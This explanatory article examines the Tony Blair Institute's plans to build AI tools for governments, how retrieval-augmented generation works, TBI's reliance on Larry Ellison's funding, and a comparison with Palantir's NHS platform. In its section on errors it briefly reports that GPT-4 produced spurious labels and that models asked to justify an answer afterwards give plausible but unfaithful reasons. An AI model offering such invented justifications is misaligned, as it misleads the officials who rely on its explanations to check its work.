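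The plans had become more definite by the time of the advert for a principal engineer, which closed on 11 January 2026, three days after Democracy for Sale's article. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the engineer to lead the building of "semantic infrastructure", which would organise a government's laws, parliamentary records, policy documents and operational data so that AI tools could find and interpret them. The tools would include decision support, "policy intelligence" and fraud detection. The engineer would be based in London but also work inside governments abroad, advising officials and training them to use AI.

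The parliamentary part of this is feasible. In November 2025 i.AI piloted Parlex, which helps officials analyse debates, parliamentary questions and select committee papers, according to the UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* describes another British tool, Assist, which analyses documents and searches government sources.

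Fraud detection software usually learns what past frauds or normal payments looked like, and flags suspicious cases for an investigator. TBI's advert gives no details, but because most people are honest, any such system risks flagging more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that the software catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest claims. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims would be honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged, since a phone call does much less harm than a stopped payment.

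The adverts say the team would improve public services as well as help leaders. Gilbert's favourite example is from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. She said that handwritten letters to the department could go unread for 50 weeks, and that some of the people who wrote them died in the meantime. Software now reads the letters and looks for signs that the writer is vulnerable, so that staff can call at once. This seems a more obviously good use of AI than advising presidents, and it is much easier to check whether it works.

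### How software answers from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant passages in a ministry's files and gives them to a language model along with the question, because the model has no access to the files by itself. The January 2026 advert lists this method among its required skills, though the May 2025 adverts did not.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and labels each with its source, page and date. A second AI model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers. That model has learned to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, so "the builders left the site" and "the contractor withdrew" get similar vectors even though they share hardly any words. A keyword search could miss the connection.

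When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the program has scaled every vector to a length of 1, it can get the cosine by multiplying the two vectors' matching numbers and adding the results.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the vector for a question about late schools is (0.8, 0.6). A passage about a contractor leaving has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so it scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A passage about school meals has the vector (0.6, −0.8). It scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the program leaves it out.

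The program passes the best few passages to the language model, with instructions to write an answer using only those passages and to cite the source of each statement. In newer systems the model can also read the first results and search again if something is missing. The January advert seems to refer to this when it asks for experience of "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself.

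### An invented example

Imagine a country that has promised to build 120 schools. It planned to have 80 open by the end of September, but only 58 are. The education minister asks the tool why the programme is behind schedule. The tool has access to a budget table, the law on school buildings and the last three quarterly progress reports.

It finds a passage in the September report saying that 15 sites are waiting for land titles. A second search finds section 14 of the law, which requires the ministry to hold the title before signing a building contract. The September report also says that builders have stopped work at seven sites because they have not been paid. The two earlier reports show that the land problem has been growing since March.

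The budget table needs different treatment, because splitting a table into passages can separate the figures from their headings. A well-designed tool would have the model write a query that tells an ordinary database which rows to look up and add. The result shows that parliament approved $90m and the treasury has released $61m.

The minister gets a short answer: the programme is 22 schools behind, 15 because of land titles and seven because of unpaid builders, and the treasury has released about two-thirds of the money. Each statement links to the page or row it came from. The tool might then suggest asking the land office to deal with the 15 titles first.

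A capable official could have written the same note, perhaps in a day or two. The tool would take a minute, and the minister could ask a follow-up question without waiting for another meeting. The tool would also report the problem with the land titles plainly, whereas an official might play it down to protect whoever forgot to apply for them.

The job would be harder than this makes it sound. A site may appear as "Hill Road" in one report and "Project 31" in the budget, and somebody has to tell the software that they are the same school. Palantir handles this with what it calls an ontology, a map that ties records to real things. In many governments, the September report would also arrive late or as a scanned photocopy.

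### Where the answer could go wrong

If the land office granted ten of the titles in October but nobody uploaded the notice, the tool would still count 15 sites as waiting and correctly cite the September report. A citation shows where a statement came from, but not that it is still true. The tool also can't find figures that don't exist yet, such as the reoffending data in Gilbert's probation example.

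The search can also pick the wrong passage. A vector captures what a passage is about but contains little information about whether it is still in force, so an old version of section 14 would score almost the same as the current one. If parliament has since changed the rule on land titles, the tool could explain the delay by citing a law that no longer applies. Date labels reduce this risk if they are filled in correctly.

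Even a model that has the right documents may miss what matters in them. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, described a study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at the University of Cambridge. They used four methods to identify the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI. Five experts read the documents. A statistical program grouped words that tend to occur together. GPT-4 followed written instructions in a chat window. Finally, a script sent each document to a GPT model.

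The experts noticed assumptions and connections that the documents didn't state, while the AI models missed important context. Government reports often depend on such unstated context. For example, an experienced official may well take "discussions with the county are continuing" in a progress report to mean that the county has refused.

A subtler mistake is to join two true statements with an unsupported link. In the example, the treasury has released only part of the money and some builders have not been paid. The model might write that the builders are unpaid because the treasury held back the money. Both facts would have genuine citations, but no document supports the causal claim. The ministry may have had enough money to pay the builders but lost their invoices.

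Turobov and Coyle's chat-window method shows why citations do not remove the need to check. GPT-4 produced 713 labels for passages in the documents and attached a quotation to each, but it sometimes produced spurious material and followed its instructions inconsistently, so the researchers had to check its work throughout. Leam gives no error rate, so the study doesn't establish how often these mistakes happen. The model dates from 2024 and struggled with very long documents. Newer models handle these far better and would probably make fewer of the other mistakes too.

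Asking the model to explain its answer is an unreliable way to check it. Gilbert warned in the podcast that if users ask for reasons only after they have the answer, the model is "faking the reasoning". It writes a plausible justification that may not describe how it reached the answer. She thought this was harmless for brainstorming, where a made-up reason can still prompt a good idea, but said that people who accept the output without question can be badly misled.

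The tool's recommendation may also contain a value judgement that nobody notices. Suppose it recommends paying the seven builders before dealing with the land titles, because those schools are nearly complete and this is the quickest way to open more schools. If the seven are in the capital and the other 15 are in villages with no school, a minister might reasonably prefer to start with the villages. The tool counts every school equally because someone set the target as a number of schools.

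In the Cambridge study, the automatic script processed each document separately and produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then wrote rules for merging them, which left nine. The chat-window method produced 12 themes and the statistical program 14. All the methods covered the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. But as Leam points out, whoever writes the merging rules decides which themes exist. A better model would not solve this, because someone would still have to say which differences matter. In a TBI tool, engineers in London would make some of those decisions when they wrote its instructions, and a minister abroad might never see them.

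The two methods that used GPT models also sent the documents to an outside company, which some governments' rules would forbid. TBI would have the same problem with any product built on another company's model, unless the model ran on the government's own computers. The January advert calls for systems that work in "secure government environments" but does not specify where the model would run.

### Kidron's objection

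Kidron told Geoghegan and colleagues that political decision-making by black-box technologies was "antithetical to trust and democracy". She said politicians should think their policies through, take responsibility for the consequences and be open about their arguments and the results.

Part of this objection is about secrecy, since voters and opposition parties cannot challenge a tool's advice if nobody can see how the tool reached it. The rest of the objection would apply to a fully transparent tool too, because a minister who adopts even a good policy from a machine without thinking about it has not done the job.

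The best reply is that a tool which cites its sources gives advice, and the minister still decides. The education minister in the example can open the September report, ring the land office and reject the suggestion. She will also have to defend her choice in parliament, where saying that the software recommended it would be poorly received. Ministers have always relied on advice they could not fully check. Gilbert said in the podcast that officials heavily filter what reaches ministers, including news of problems, and that tools like these would let leaders challenge the people who work for them.

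Gilbert's article on policymaking has a good example of what such a tool could add. In 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said that softer words had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert found no polling on this, but there were decades of research on how labels affect the way people treat former prisoners. A search tool could have given the minister that research within minutes. She concedes that no study shows that the word "resident" itself reduces reoffending. Even after reading the research, the minister might have banned the word because he thought it wrong to speak of prisoners that way, and he could have defended that as a political judgement.

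Gilbert also often cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had about 284 experts predict political and social trends. In her telling, they did only slightly better than guesswork and worse than someone simply extending past trends. This is a good reason for ministers to distrust their own confidence, but it doesn't answer Kidron's worry about who takes responsibility for a decision, because voters can remove a minister who predicts badly.

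The reply works well for the dashboard, at least if it resembles the school example, but badly for the policy black box the former employee described. If a government put in all its policies and got a new one out, the citations would show which documents the software had used but not why it chose one policy over another. To meet Kidron's objection, the tool would have to set out several options, say who gains and loses from each, and let the minister choose. TBI would also need to publish the instructions it gives the model. Gilbert has a good record on transparency. She said that i.AI released its code and published transparency reports under a principle of "radical transparency", and that this still mattered to her at TBI. TBI does not appear to have done the same for its tools for leaders.

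### Do officials check the answers?

If ministers and officials accept all of the tool's advice, there is very little difference between advising and deciding. There is not much evidence on whether they do. *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, a paper from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, found very little evidence on how AI performs in complex or contested policy work. According to the paper, nobody has a systematic picture of where the British public sector uses AI tools, let alone whether they improve results.

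The most relevant trial is of Policy Atlas, a tool from the British charity Nesta that finds and summarises research on policies from around the world. Kanders (2026) reported in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* that 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office had used it for several weeks on real policy questions. Users said it saved a lot of time in finding evidence, but one, a principal research officer, said understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

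That is encouraging because it suggests this person kept reading critically. But it is one user's recollection, in an article by the organisation that makes the tool, and weighing evidence is part of a research officer's job. Ministers have less time for this and usually less training in it. Gilbert complained that the leaders who could gain most from AI are often too busy to learn how it works.

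Kanders also interviewed former advisers at 10 Downing Street, who wanted a tool for quickly checking whether an idea was plausible before they asked a department to work on it. This could save officials weeks of work on a hopeless plan. But advisers would see the tool's answer before consulting the department's officials, who are the people most likely to spot a mistake in it. If the software wrongly indicated that an idea had failed elsewhere, the department might never hear of the idea.

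A proper test would be to give officials answers with planted mistakes, such as a citation of a repealed law or an unsupported causal claim, and count how many they catch. TBI could run one on its own tools fairly cheaply, ideally including some ministers, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

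## Who pays for the work, and can the institute afford it?

TBI could probably pay for a small AI team out of its ordinary income. It took in more than $160m in 2024, and a team of 25 might cost about $5m a year. A much larger team would need a donor. Larry Ellison, whose grants have recently equalled more than a third of TBI's income, reportedly declined to fund the project.

### The 2024 accounts

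TBI's latest published accounts appear to be those for 2024, the year before the AI Incubator started. Its 2025 accounts were due at Companies House by 30 September 2026, and Amin and Geoghegan were still using the 2024 figures five days earlier.

The Tony Blair Institute gave these figures for 2024 and the year before:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | $145.3m | $161.3m |
| Operating expenses | $152.8m | $163.0m |
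| Deficit before tax | $7.3m | $1.2m |
| Total deficit | $2.2m | $4.3m |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $37.4m | $33.1m |

The "£3.2m loss" in Democracy for Sale's article is TBI's total deficit of $4.3m. Currency movements and tax, which had little to do with how TBI ran its projects, accounted for $3.1m of it. The pre-tax deficit was $1.2m, less than 1% of turnover, so TBI came close to its stated aim to "roughly break even". In 2023, currency movements and tax had instead reduced the deficit, from $7.3m to $2.2m. The total loss therefore almost doubled in a year when the underlying result improved by about $6m.

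TBI's thin reserves are a better reason for concern. It spent about $13.6m a month in 2024, so its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) would have covered less than two and a half months of spending. Its $34.9m in cash would have lasted about as long. Staff costs also rose by 24% that year, according to InfluenceWatch, while turnover rose by 11%. An organisation with steady fees from many customers can operate for years with reserves this small, but TBI gets a large part of its money from one man.

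### Ellison's donations, year by year

The usual figure for Ellison's support is £257m since 2021. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, described this as money "donated or pledged", and most of it was pledged. *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, Agência Pública's version of the same investigation, reported that Ellison's foundation gave $130m between 2021 and 2023 and had pledged another $218m since. The total is $348m, or about £257m at the exchange rate of the time.

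American foundations must file public tax returns, so anyone can check most of the payments. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, a page in a database for fundraisers, lists three grants to TBI, of $44.0m, $52.5m and $70.0m. It dates them 2023, 2024 and 2025, each a year too late. It shows the $70.0m grant with total expenses of $76.4m, and ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, gives that expense figure for 2024. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists the $44.0m grant next to the foundation's revenue for 2022.

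| Year | Foundation's total giving | Paid to TBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $41.4m | about $33.5m |
| 2022 | $45.2m | $44.0m |
| 2023 | $54.7m | $52.5m |
| 2024 | $76.4m | $70.0m |

The 2021 payment is an estimate, reached by subtracting the next two years' grants from Agência Pública's $130m.

By the end of 2024, TBI had received about $200m. The 2024 grant was probably part of the $218m pledge, in which case another $148m was still to come. Intellispect gives $318.4m as the total the foundation "awarded" in 2022, but the foundation paid out only $45.2m that year. The remaining $273m was presumably for later years. Subtracting the $52.5m that TBI received in 2023 leaves about $221m, very close to the reported pledge. Ellison seems to have made one very large promise in about 2022 and to have been paying it in instalments.

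At the 2024 rate, $148m would last until early 2027, so TBI will soon need a new pledge unless it already has one. The foundation had only $107.2m in net assets at the end of 2024, so Ellison would have to put in more money to complete the existing pledge. He can easily afford to, so the risk for TBI is that he loses interest. He added $178.9m in 2023 alone, and Geoghegan and Bulman put his fortune at almost $400bn in September 2025.

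The £257m also leaves out some earlier gifts. Granted AI, another fundraising database, lists a $10m gift in 2020 from Ellison's foundation to the Tony Blair Foundation, an American charity linked to the institute. Impala's *THE LARRY ELLISON FOUNDATION* lists a total of $25m in gifts to the same charity, without dates. These databases may be unreliable, since Granted AI classifies the Tony Blair Foundation as an animal charity.

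Grants from Ellison's foundation were equal to 36% of TBI's turnover in 2023 and 43% in 2024. TBI has insisted that he is just one of many major funders, and it does have others, including governments that pay for advice and companies that pay membership fees. But between 2023 and 2024 the foundation's grant grew by $17.5m and turnover by only $16m, so TBI's income from everyone else appears to have fallen slightly. The comparison is approximate, because TBI may not record a grant in the year the foundation pays it. Even so, without Ellison's money TBI would have to shrink a great deal or find another billionaire to fund it.

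### Did Ellison decline to fund the AI Incubator?

Unnamed sources told Geoghegan and colleagues that Ellison had backed out of funding TBI's AI Incubator and that TBI paid for it with money from elsewhere in the organisation. The sources gave no amount and no reason for his change of mind. Nothing suggests that he stopped funding the rest of TBI's work.

The tax returns make the story more plausible but can't confirm it, since the latest covers 2024 and the team started in 2025. Kindora lists the purpose of all three grants to TBI as supporting "effective governance work in Africa". A team in London developing software for Gulf governments would hardly fit that description, so TBI would probably have needed a separate gift. Ellison could have refused it without going back on his pledge.

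TBI's own defence of the donations also suggests limits on how it can spend them. Macon-Cooney, one of the AI Incubator's two leaders, has said that there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". TBI can spend a ring-fenced gift only on an agreed purpose. If Ellison's grants are ring-fenced for Africa, TBI can't simply move them to a software team.

Even if Ellison declined to fund the AI Incubator, his money may have made it affordable for TBI. If TBI had planned to spend $10m of its own fees on work in Africa, and Ellison's grant then covered that work, TBI could spend its $10m on something else, such as the Incubator, without breaking any promise it made about the grant.

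### Did the donations turn staff into salespeople for Oracle?

Even when a donation is ring-fenced, the donor may still influence the organisation more generally. Reporters for the 2025 investigation spoke to 29 current and former staff, mostly anonymously. Several said their work turned into promoting technology, often Oracle's, after Ellison's large donations began. One former employee told Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin of "being pulled into what felt a lot like tech sales and tech PR". Agência Pública drew on accounts from more than a dozen former staff who had worked on nine countries in the Global South, and reported that some described acting as a "sales engine" for Oracle.

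The interviewees said that TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats by 2023. They also said that Oracle employees put meetings in TBI staff's calendars to "scope out opportunities" in the countries TBI advised, and that one TBI employee had the job of "scaling and managing" the partnership. A former employee recalled that officials in Kenya had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". The two organisations also shared a director, Awo Ablo. Companies House's *Filing history for TONY BLAIR INSTITUTE (10505963)* shows that she joined TBI's board in August 2019, and Geoghegan and Bulman report that she came to sit on Oracle's too.

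TBI's own financial papers support part of this. They show that it gave "tech-related support" to about one in five of the countries it worked in in 2020 and more than four in five in 2022. The increase coincided with Ellison's money, but also with the pandemic, when many governments suddenly wanted digital vaccine records, so Ellison may not have caused all of it.

In an August 2024 paper on the NHS, TBI saw "good reasons" for building new digital health records with an existing Oracle system and called the use of Palantir's hospital data platform "a controversial option". The platform was controversial, and the paper would have been worse without that point, though a reader who knew who TBI's biggest donor was could fairly be suspicious.

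Some of the other examples are weaker evidence of Ellison's influence than they seem. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that countries should unify their data, and that the NHS's was too "fragmented". In a paper published two weeks later, TBI called Britain's data "fragmented and unfit for purpose". But TBI must have written most of that paper before Ellison spoke, and it had already called for a single point of access to NHS data in May 2024. Ellison and Blair plainly agree, but the timing does not show that Ellison gave TBI its opinion.

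The investigation also described a 2020 draft AI policy for Ethiopia in which TBI staff recommended introducing self-driving cars while the country was close to civil war. This was bad advice, but it came before the donations that make up the £257m, so Ellison's later money can't explain it.

Only one former employee in the published articles criticised TBI under his own name. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa in 2022 and 2023, said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable electricity and cybersecurity. "You have to downplay those negative things," he told Agência Pública. He complained that TBI was too keen on technology in general, and the articles do not quote him on Oracle. The claim that staff were selling for Oracle therefore comes from unnamed people, though there were quite a few of them, in different countries.

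TBI rejected the claim. A spokesperson said that TBI and Oracle are separate entities that work together to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that TBI "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests". TBI also said that it takes no part in its clients' technology purchases and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin themselves said there was no suggestion of illegality.

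TBI's reply and the staff's accounts could both be true, because an adviser can stay out of the formal purchase and still have arranged the meeting where a minister first heard of the product. The published parts of TBI's reply do not explain why Oracle's staff were looking for opportunities in TBI's calendars. The reporters did not identify a contract that Oracle won because of TBI. The interviews are good evidence that many staff felt they were working for Oracle, but weaker evidence of how much business that work brought Oracle.

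### What might the AI team cost?

TBI has not published the size or budget of its AI Incubator, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose the team has 25 people, who cost an average of £150,000 a year each, including employer's taxes and pensions. The total would be £3.75m a year, or about $5m, which is 3% of TBI's turnover in 2024 and 15% of its net assets.

The assumed average of £150,000 per person is fairly high, since TBI's entire spending in 2024, including offices and travel, was about $207,000 (roughly £154,000) per employee. But good AI engineers are expensive. If three people each earned £370,000, the team's reported top pay, they would take £1.1m of the £3.75m, leaving £120,000 for each of the other 22. The top salaries are striking for a non-profit, but a few of them would not determine whether TBI could afford the team.

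TBI could find $5m without Ellison. Cutting about 25 jobs elsewhere would save roughly that much in a full year, and TBI cut dozens of jobs in late 2025. Raising the money from its corporate network would be harder, since 200 companies would have to pay the basic $25,000 fee. If TBI had added the cost to its 2024 budget, its deficit before tax would have been about $6m instead of $1.2m. That would be uncomfortable, but its reserves could have covered the extra cost for a few years.

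A team of 100 at the same average cost would need £15m (about $20m) a year, equal to 12% of turnover and 61% of net assets. TBI could not pay that for long without a large donor, deep cuts or paying customers. The phrase "spending heavily", from Democracy for Sale's article, would fairly describe a team of that size but would be odd for a team of 25.

Wages are only part of what software costs. TBI would also have to pay for computing, including a fee to the language model's maker each time someone asked a question. This might be fairly cheap for a tool that only a president's office uses. Security approval could cost more, because governments normally want to test software before they let it handle confidential files. That can take months, and TBI would have to keep paying its engineers in the meantime. It would also need people to sell the product and to help users when it stops working,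 including at night.

Much of this cost grows with every new customer. If each government needs three people to connect its records, train its officials and fix problems, at the same £150,000 each, every customer adds £450,000. With ten customers, TBI would spend £4.5m a year on support, more than it spent on the team that built the product, and would have to charge each government £825,000 to cover both. With three customers, it would have to charge each £1.7m.

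## Could the institute rival Palantir?

TBI has almost no chance of rivalling Palantir in its main business, software that hospitals, armies and large companies use to run their daily work. It has a better chance of selling smaller applications to the offices of presidents and prime ministers, but many others could sell these too. Palantir is also far larger than TBI. Its twenty largest customers paid it an average of $93.9m each in 2025, according to its annual filing, and two such customers would bring in more than TBI earned from all its work in 2024.

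### How Palantir's software works

The NHS Federated Data Platform, which Palantir supplies to the health service in England, is a good example of what the company sells. Hospitals keep their records in many separate systems. Staff booking an operation may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre, according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs (Powell, 2026). The platform runs on Foundry, Palantir's main product for managing data.

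Engineers start by setting up feeds from the hospital's existing databases into Foundry, which presents the data together. The old databases stay in use, and the patient record system remains the official clinical record. Each trust, which runs one or more hospitals, has its own version of the platform and controls the data in it, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform infrastructure*.

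Engineers then build the ontology, which ties those records to real things. Bartlett, who led the 150-person NHS team that built the platform, explained how this works in *Inside FDP*, a series for the magazine Computer Weekly. The ontology contains "objects" such as patients, beds and theatre sessions, which are blocks of time in an operating theatre. Each object has its own definition and is linked to others. A theatre session, for instance, links to the patient, the surgeon's schedule and the recovery bed.

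The hospital also has to decide who may see what. Access can depend on a person's job and their reason for looking, and the same restrictions apply to any analysis based on the data. A porter might see that a bed is free without seeing why the last patient was in it. The software logs who looked at what. When hospitals send data to NHS England for national planning, a program from another company, IQVIA, removes names and NHS numbers.

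The applications become useful only then. Bartlett gives the example of a cancelled theatre session. In a typical hospital, a scheduler cancels it in one system, but the waiting list may not be updated until overnight. Meanwhile, a colleague may offer a patient a slot that no longer exists. On Foundry, the scheduler performs a single "cancel" action, and the software checks that the scheduler has permission, records the change and updates everything linked to the session.

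Some applications also collect information that no hospital system held before. Staff who arrange for patients to go home used to track transport, medicines and home care on spreadsheets. They can now confirm each on the platform, so the ward can see when a bed will soon be free.

Palantir added language models to its software in 2023. A hospital manager can type a question in ordinary English, and the model follows the links in the ontology to find the answer. Palantir gets these models from other companies, as TBI plans to.

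Palantir's engineers work alongside customers to make the software work and to learn what to build next. AI is starting to do some of their job. Bartlett described a tool that turns a plain description of a task into a working application, and said hospital staff at one NHS event had built applications in two days.

Bartlett helped to build the system and is enthusiastic about it, but others in the NHS are less impressed. Some trusts said that switching to the platform would lose them features they already had, and a network of NHS data chiefs wrote that existing local tools were better. In the last article of the series, Bartlett replied that these critics were judging the platform as a reporting tool, when its purpose is to help staff run hospitals. But he conceded that its reporting features are less mature than those of well-configured rivals such as Microsoft's Power BI. A delivery dashboard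 is largely a reporting tool, so TBI would be competing with Palantir where Palantir is weakest, but also with Microsoft.

### How big is Palantir?

Palantir took in $4.5bn in 2025, 54% of it from governments. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3bn, up 96% on a year earlier, and it expects about $8.53bn for the whole year (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). At the third-quarter rate, Palantir takes in TBI's annual turnover every six or seven days.

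The difference in staff is much smaller. Palantir had 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025, five to six times TBI's average headcount for 2024. It brought in about $1m per employee, compared with about $205,000 at TBI. That gap helps explain why TBI's leaders would like to sell software as well as advice.

*Revealed*, an investigation by Colbert (2026) for the news site The Nerve, puts the total value of Palantir's contracts in Britain since 2014 at just over £992m. Colbert compiled this unofficial total from freedom of information requests, departmental spending records and reported contracts. About £620m of it had already been spent, and the government had committed the other £372m or so but not yet paid it.

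The £372m depends on two contracts running to their full value. It combines a £240.6m deal that the Ministry of Defence awarded in December 2025 with the £131.6m left on the NHS contract. The NHS contract is worth up to £330m, and the NHS spent £198.4m of that in the first two years.

NHS England itself announced the £330m, as Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) reported. Colbert's spending figure is harder to reconcile with the official papers. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* reports that the published contract put the first three years at £182m, less than he says the NHS spent in two. His figure may include tax or related work, or the NHS may have spent the money faster than planned. Readers can't check this in the published contract because NHS England blacked out most of its second and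 third parts.

### The NHS break clause

The NHS contract began in March 2024 and could last seven years, but NHS England committed to only three. It could then extend the contract by two years and after that by one year at a time, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. The chance to leave in March 2027 became known as the break clause. To use it, NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026.

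The government decided not to end Palantir's NHS contract yet. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that the search for a new one would start in the second half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reported that Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". The government is therefore taking the two-year extension but giving up the two one-year extensions after it.

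Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated that the contract will end in March 2029, and a Palantir spokesperson also welcomed the decision, calling it good news for patients. Palantir may have more reason to be pleased, because Frith did not say whether the company could bid for the new contract.

The timetable is also tight. Frith expects the tender to take 18 months. If it starts in July 2027, the NHS will choose a supplier in January 2029 and have about two months to move. If it starts in December 2027, the old contract will run out before the NHS chooses a supplier.

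Moving would be hard even with more time. NHS England says it owns the shared data model and everything its own staff build, and can export its data whenever it likes. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. But medConfidential (2026), a patient privacy campaign group, found more than a thousand mentions of Palantir in the technical description of the data model, including a web address for a Palantir server. Bartlett rejects the claim that the NHS owns nothing, but he says every data feed and application would need rebuilding on a new platform, a task he calls "monumental". This lock-in protects Palantir from competitors far stronger than TBI.

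Palantir won the NHS contract in 2023 against bidders including Oracle (Ellison's company) and IBM, which bid with the British data company Quantexa. An all-British group of smaller companies also lost. Bartlett thinks that no British company yet offers everything that Foundry does. But the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) said that other companies could supply this kind of software, and urged the government to build a replacement itself or find a British supplier.

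Even if the committee is right, TBI is unlikely to replace Palantir. NHS England tested bidders in 2023 on their finances, technical ability and data security, and TBI has small financial reserves. It could more easily sell an application through the platform's Solution Exchange, a marketplace where other suppliers offer products to hospitals, but it would then be building on Palantir's software.

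### How alike are they?

| | TBI | Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Planned applications for political leaders, such as a delivery dashboard | Platforms that join up data and run operations |
| Data handled | Mainly laws, policy papers and progress reports, with some operational data planned | Patient, military, intelligence and business records |
| Staff | 786 on average in 2024, few of them in the AI team | 4,429 at the end of 2025 |
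| Revenue | $161.3m in 2024, before the AI team existed | $4.5bn in 2025, and about $8.5bn expected in 2026 |
| Security approval | None announced for its AI tools | Passed NHS England's data security assessment, among others |
| Customers | Governments in more than 40 countries, but no named buyer of its AI tools | 954 at the end of 2025 |

The comparison with Palantir has some basis. Both organisations place staff inside governments and want to sell software that helps customers make decisions. TBI's planned "semantic infrastructure" sounds like an ontology for laws and policy documents. TBI is also interested in fraud detection, which goes well beyond briefing ministers.

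But the products that insiders described would mostly read documents and track targets, and a government could carry on without them. A minister would have to ring an official if the delivery dashboard stopped working for an afternoon, whereas staff might have to cancel operations if a hospital's theatre scheduling stopped. NHS England's contract therefore requires yearly tests of how the platform would recover from a failure, and lets the NHS take control of the service in an emergency. A supplier has to pay for that kind of reliability before it can win the work.

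### Is the plan "insane"?

The former TBI employee who called the plan insane asked what would stop OpenAI from doing the same thing. Nothing would, since the leading AI companies already sell to governments and own the models that TBI would have to rent. But there are so few heads of government that these companies might not bother to make a special product for them.

In the earlier illustration of TBI's costs, it would break even with ten customers each paying £825,000 a year. If all of the world's roughly 190 national governments paid that much, they would spend about £157m ($210m) a year in total. That is more than TBI's turnover, but about 2.5% of the revenue Palantir expects this year. A market that size could keep TBI busy without attracting much attention from much larger companies.

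The greater danger to TBI is that the AI companies take the market without meaning to. A general chatbot with access to a ministry's files could already do much of what the imaginary education minister needed. If a government buys one for all its officials, the president's office may see no reason to pay TBI £825,000 for another tool.

Coldicutt doubted that tools would pay well without scale, and told Geoghegan and colleagues that even OpenAI was still working out how to make money from AI. Palantir makes a great deal of money by building on other companies' models, so TBI's basic idea is sound. But Palantir spreads the cost of its software over 954 customers, which supports Coldicutt's point about scale.

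TBI would need far fewer than that to cover the cost of a small team. Ten customers would be about a quarter of the countries where it works. But many of those countries are poor, and Ellison's grants for work in Africa suggest that donors pay for much of the help they get. A government that gets TBI's advice for free is unlikely to pay £825,000 a year for its dashboard. This may be why insiders mentioned the Gulf states, which could easily afford it.

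TBI's best advantage is its access to leaders. Palantir says in its filing that smaller technology companies often can't compete for large, complex projects because installation costs too much and sales take too long. TBI's advisers already work near presidents and prime ministers, so they could show a leader a prototype and revise it within a week. They also know from experience that a delivery unit achieves little if the leader ignores it, which an engineer new to government might learn only after spending months perfecting a dashboard.

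However, access to a leader can end suddenly. A new president may drop the old one's advisers and their software together. Hospital schedulers stay when the government changes, and they would complain loudly about losing a system they used every day. To last, TBI's tools would need to be useful to permanent officials as well as to the leader who ordered them.

### Who gains from cheaper AI?

AI models are quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests was falling about 13-fold a year. This helps TBI, which has no model of its own, but prices fall just as much for every other company that rents a model.

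It also wouldn't save TBI much. If a president's office asked 200 questions a day for 250 working days a year, at 10p each, the model would cost £5,000 a year. In the earlier illustration, the three people supporting that customer cost £450,000. Even a free model would cut the cost of serving the customer by only about 1%.

AI-written code could matter more. In the same illustration, the development team cost £3.75m a year. If AI let TBI build the same products with half the team, the break-even price per customer would fall from £1.7m to about £1.1m with three customers, and from £825,000 to about £640,000 with ten. The saving per customer is largest when few customers share the cost, so cheaper code helps a small seller more than a large one. This is probably the best economic argument for TBI's plan.

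It also helps TBI's potential customers, who could build software themselves instead of buying it. Palantir says that it is "fundamentally competing" with organisations that try to do this. If hospital staff can make a working application in two days, a finance ministry with a couple of good engineers might make its own delivery dashboard in a few weeks. The ministry would still have to maintain the dashboard, and many governments would struggle to hire even two good engineers, though the richer ones that could afford TBI's software would struggle least.

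AI has not yet removed the need for people. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in August 2025 that he wanted to cut the workforce to about 3,600 while increasing revenue, but headcount grew by 13% that year, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue grew much faster, so each employee brought in more money, but Palantir still needed more staff. TBI would probably need more too, because connecting a ministry's records and persuading officials to use the result involve work beyond writing code.

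### What happened to i.AI and Faculty

Gilbert built a similar team, i.AI, before she joined TBI. Unlike TBI, i.AI was part of the British government, so it didn't have to sell its tools and its staff could work with departments as colleagues.

Some of what it built reached users, including Parlex, the parliamentary research tool. The Scottish Government used another tool, Consult, to sort public responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. Each does a particular government job that an ordinary chatbot would do less conveniently.

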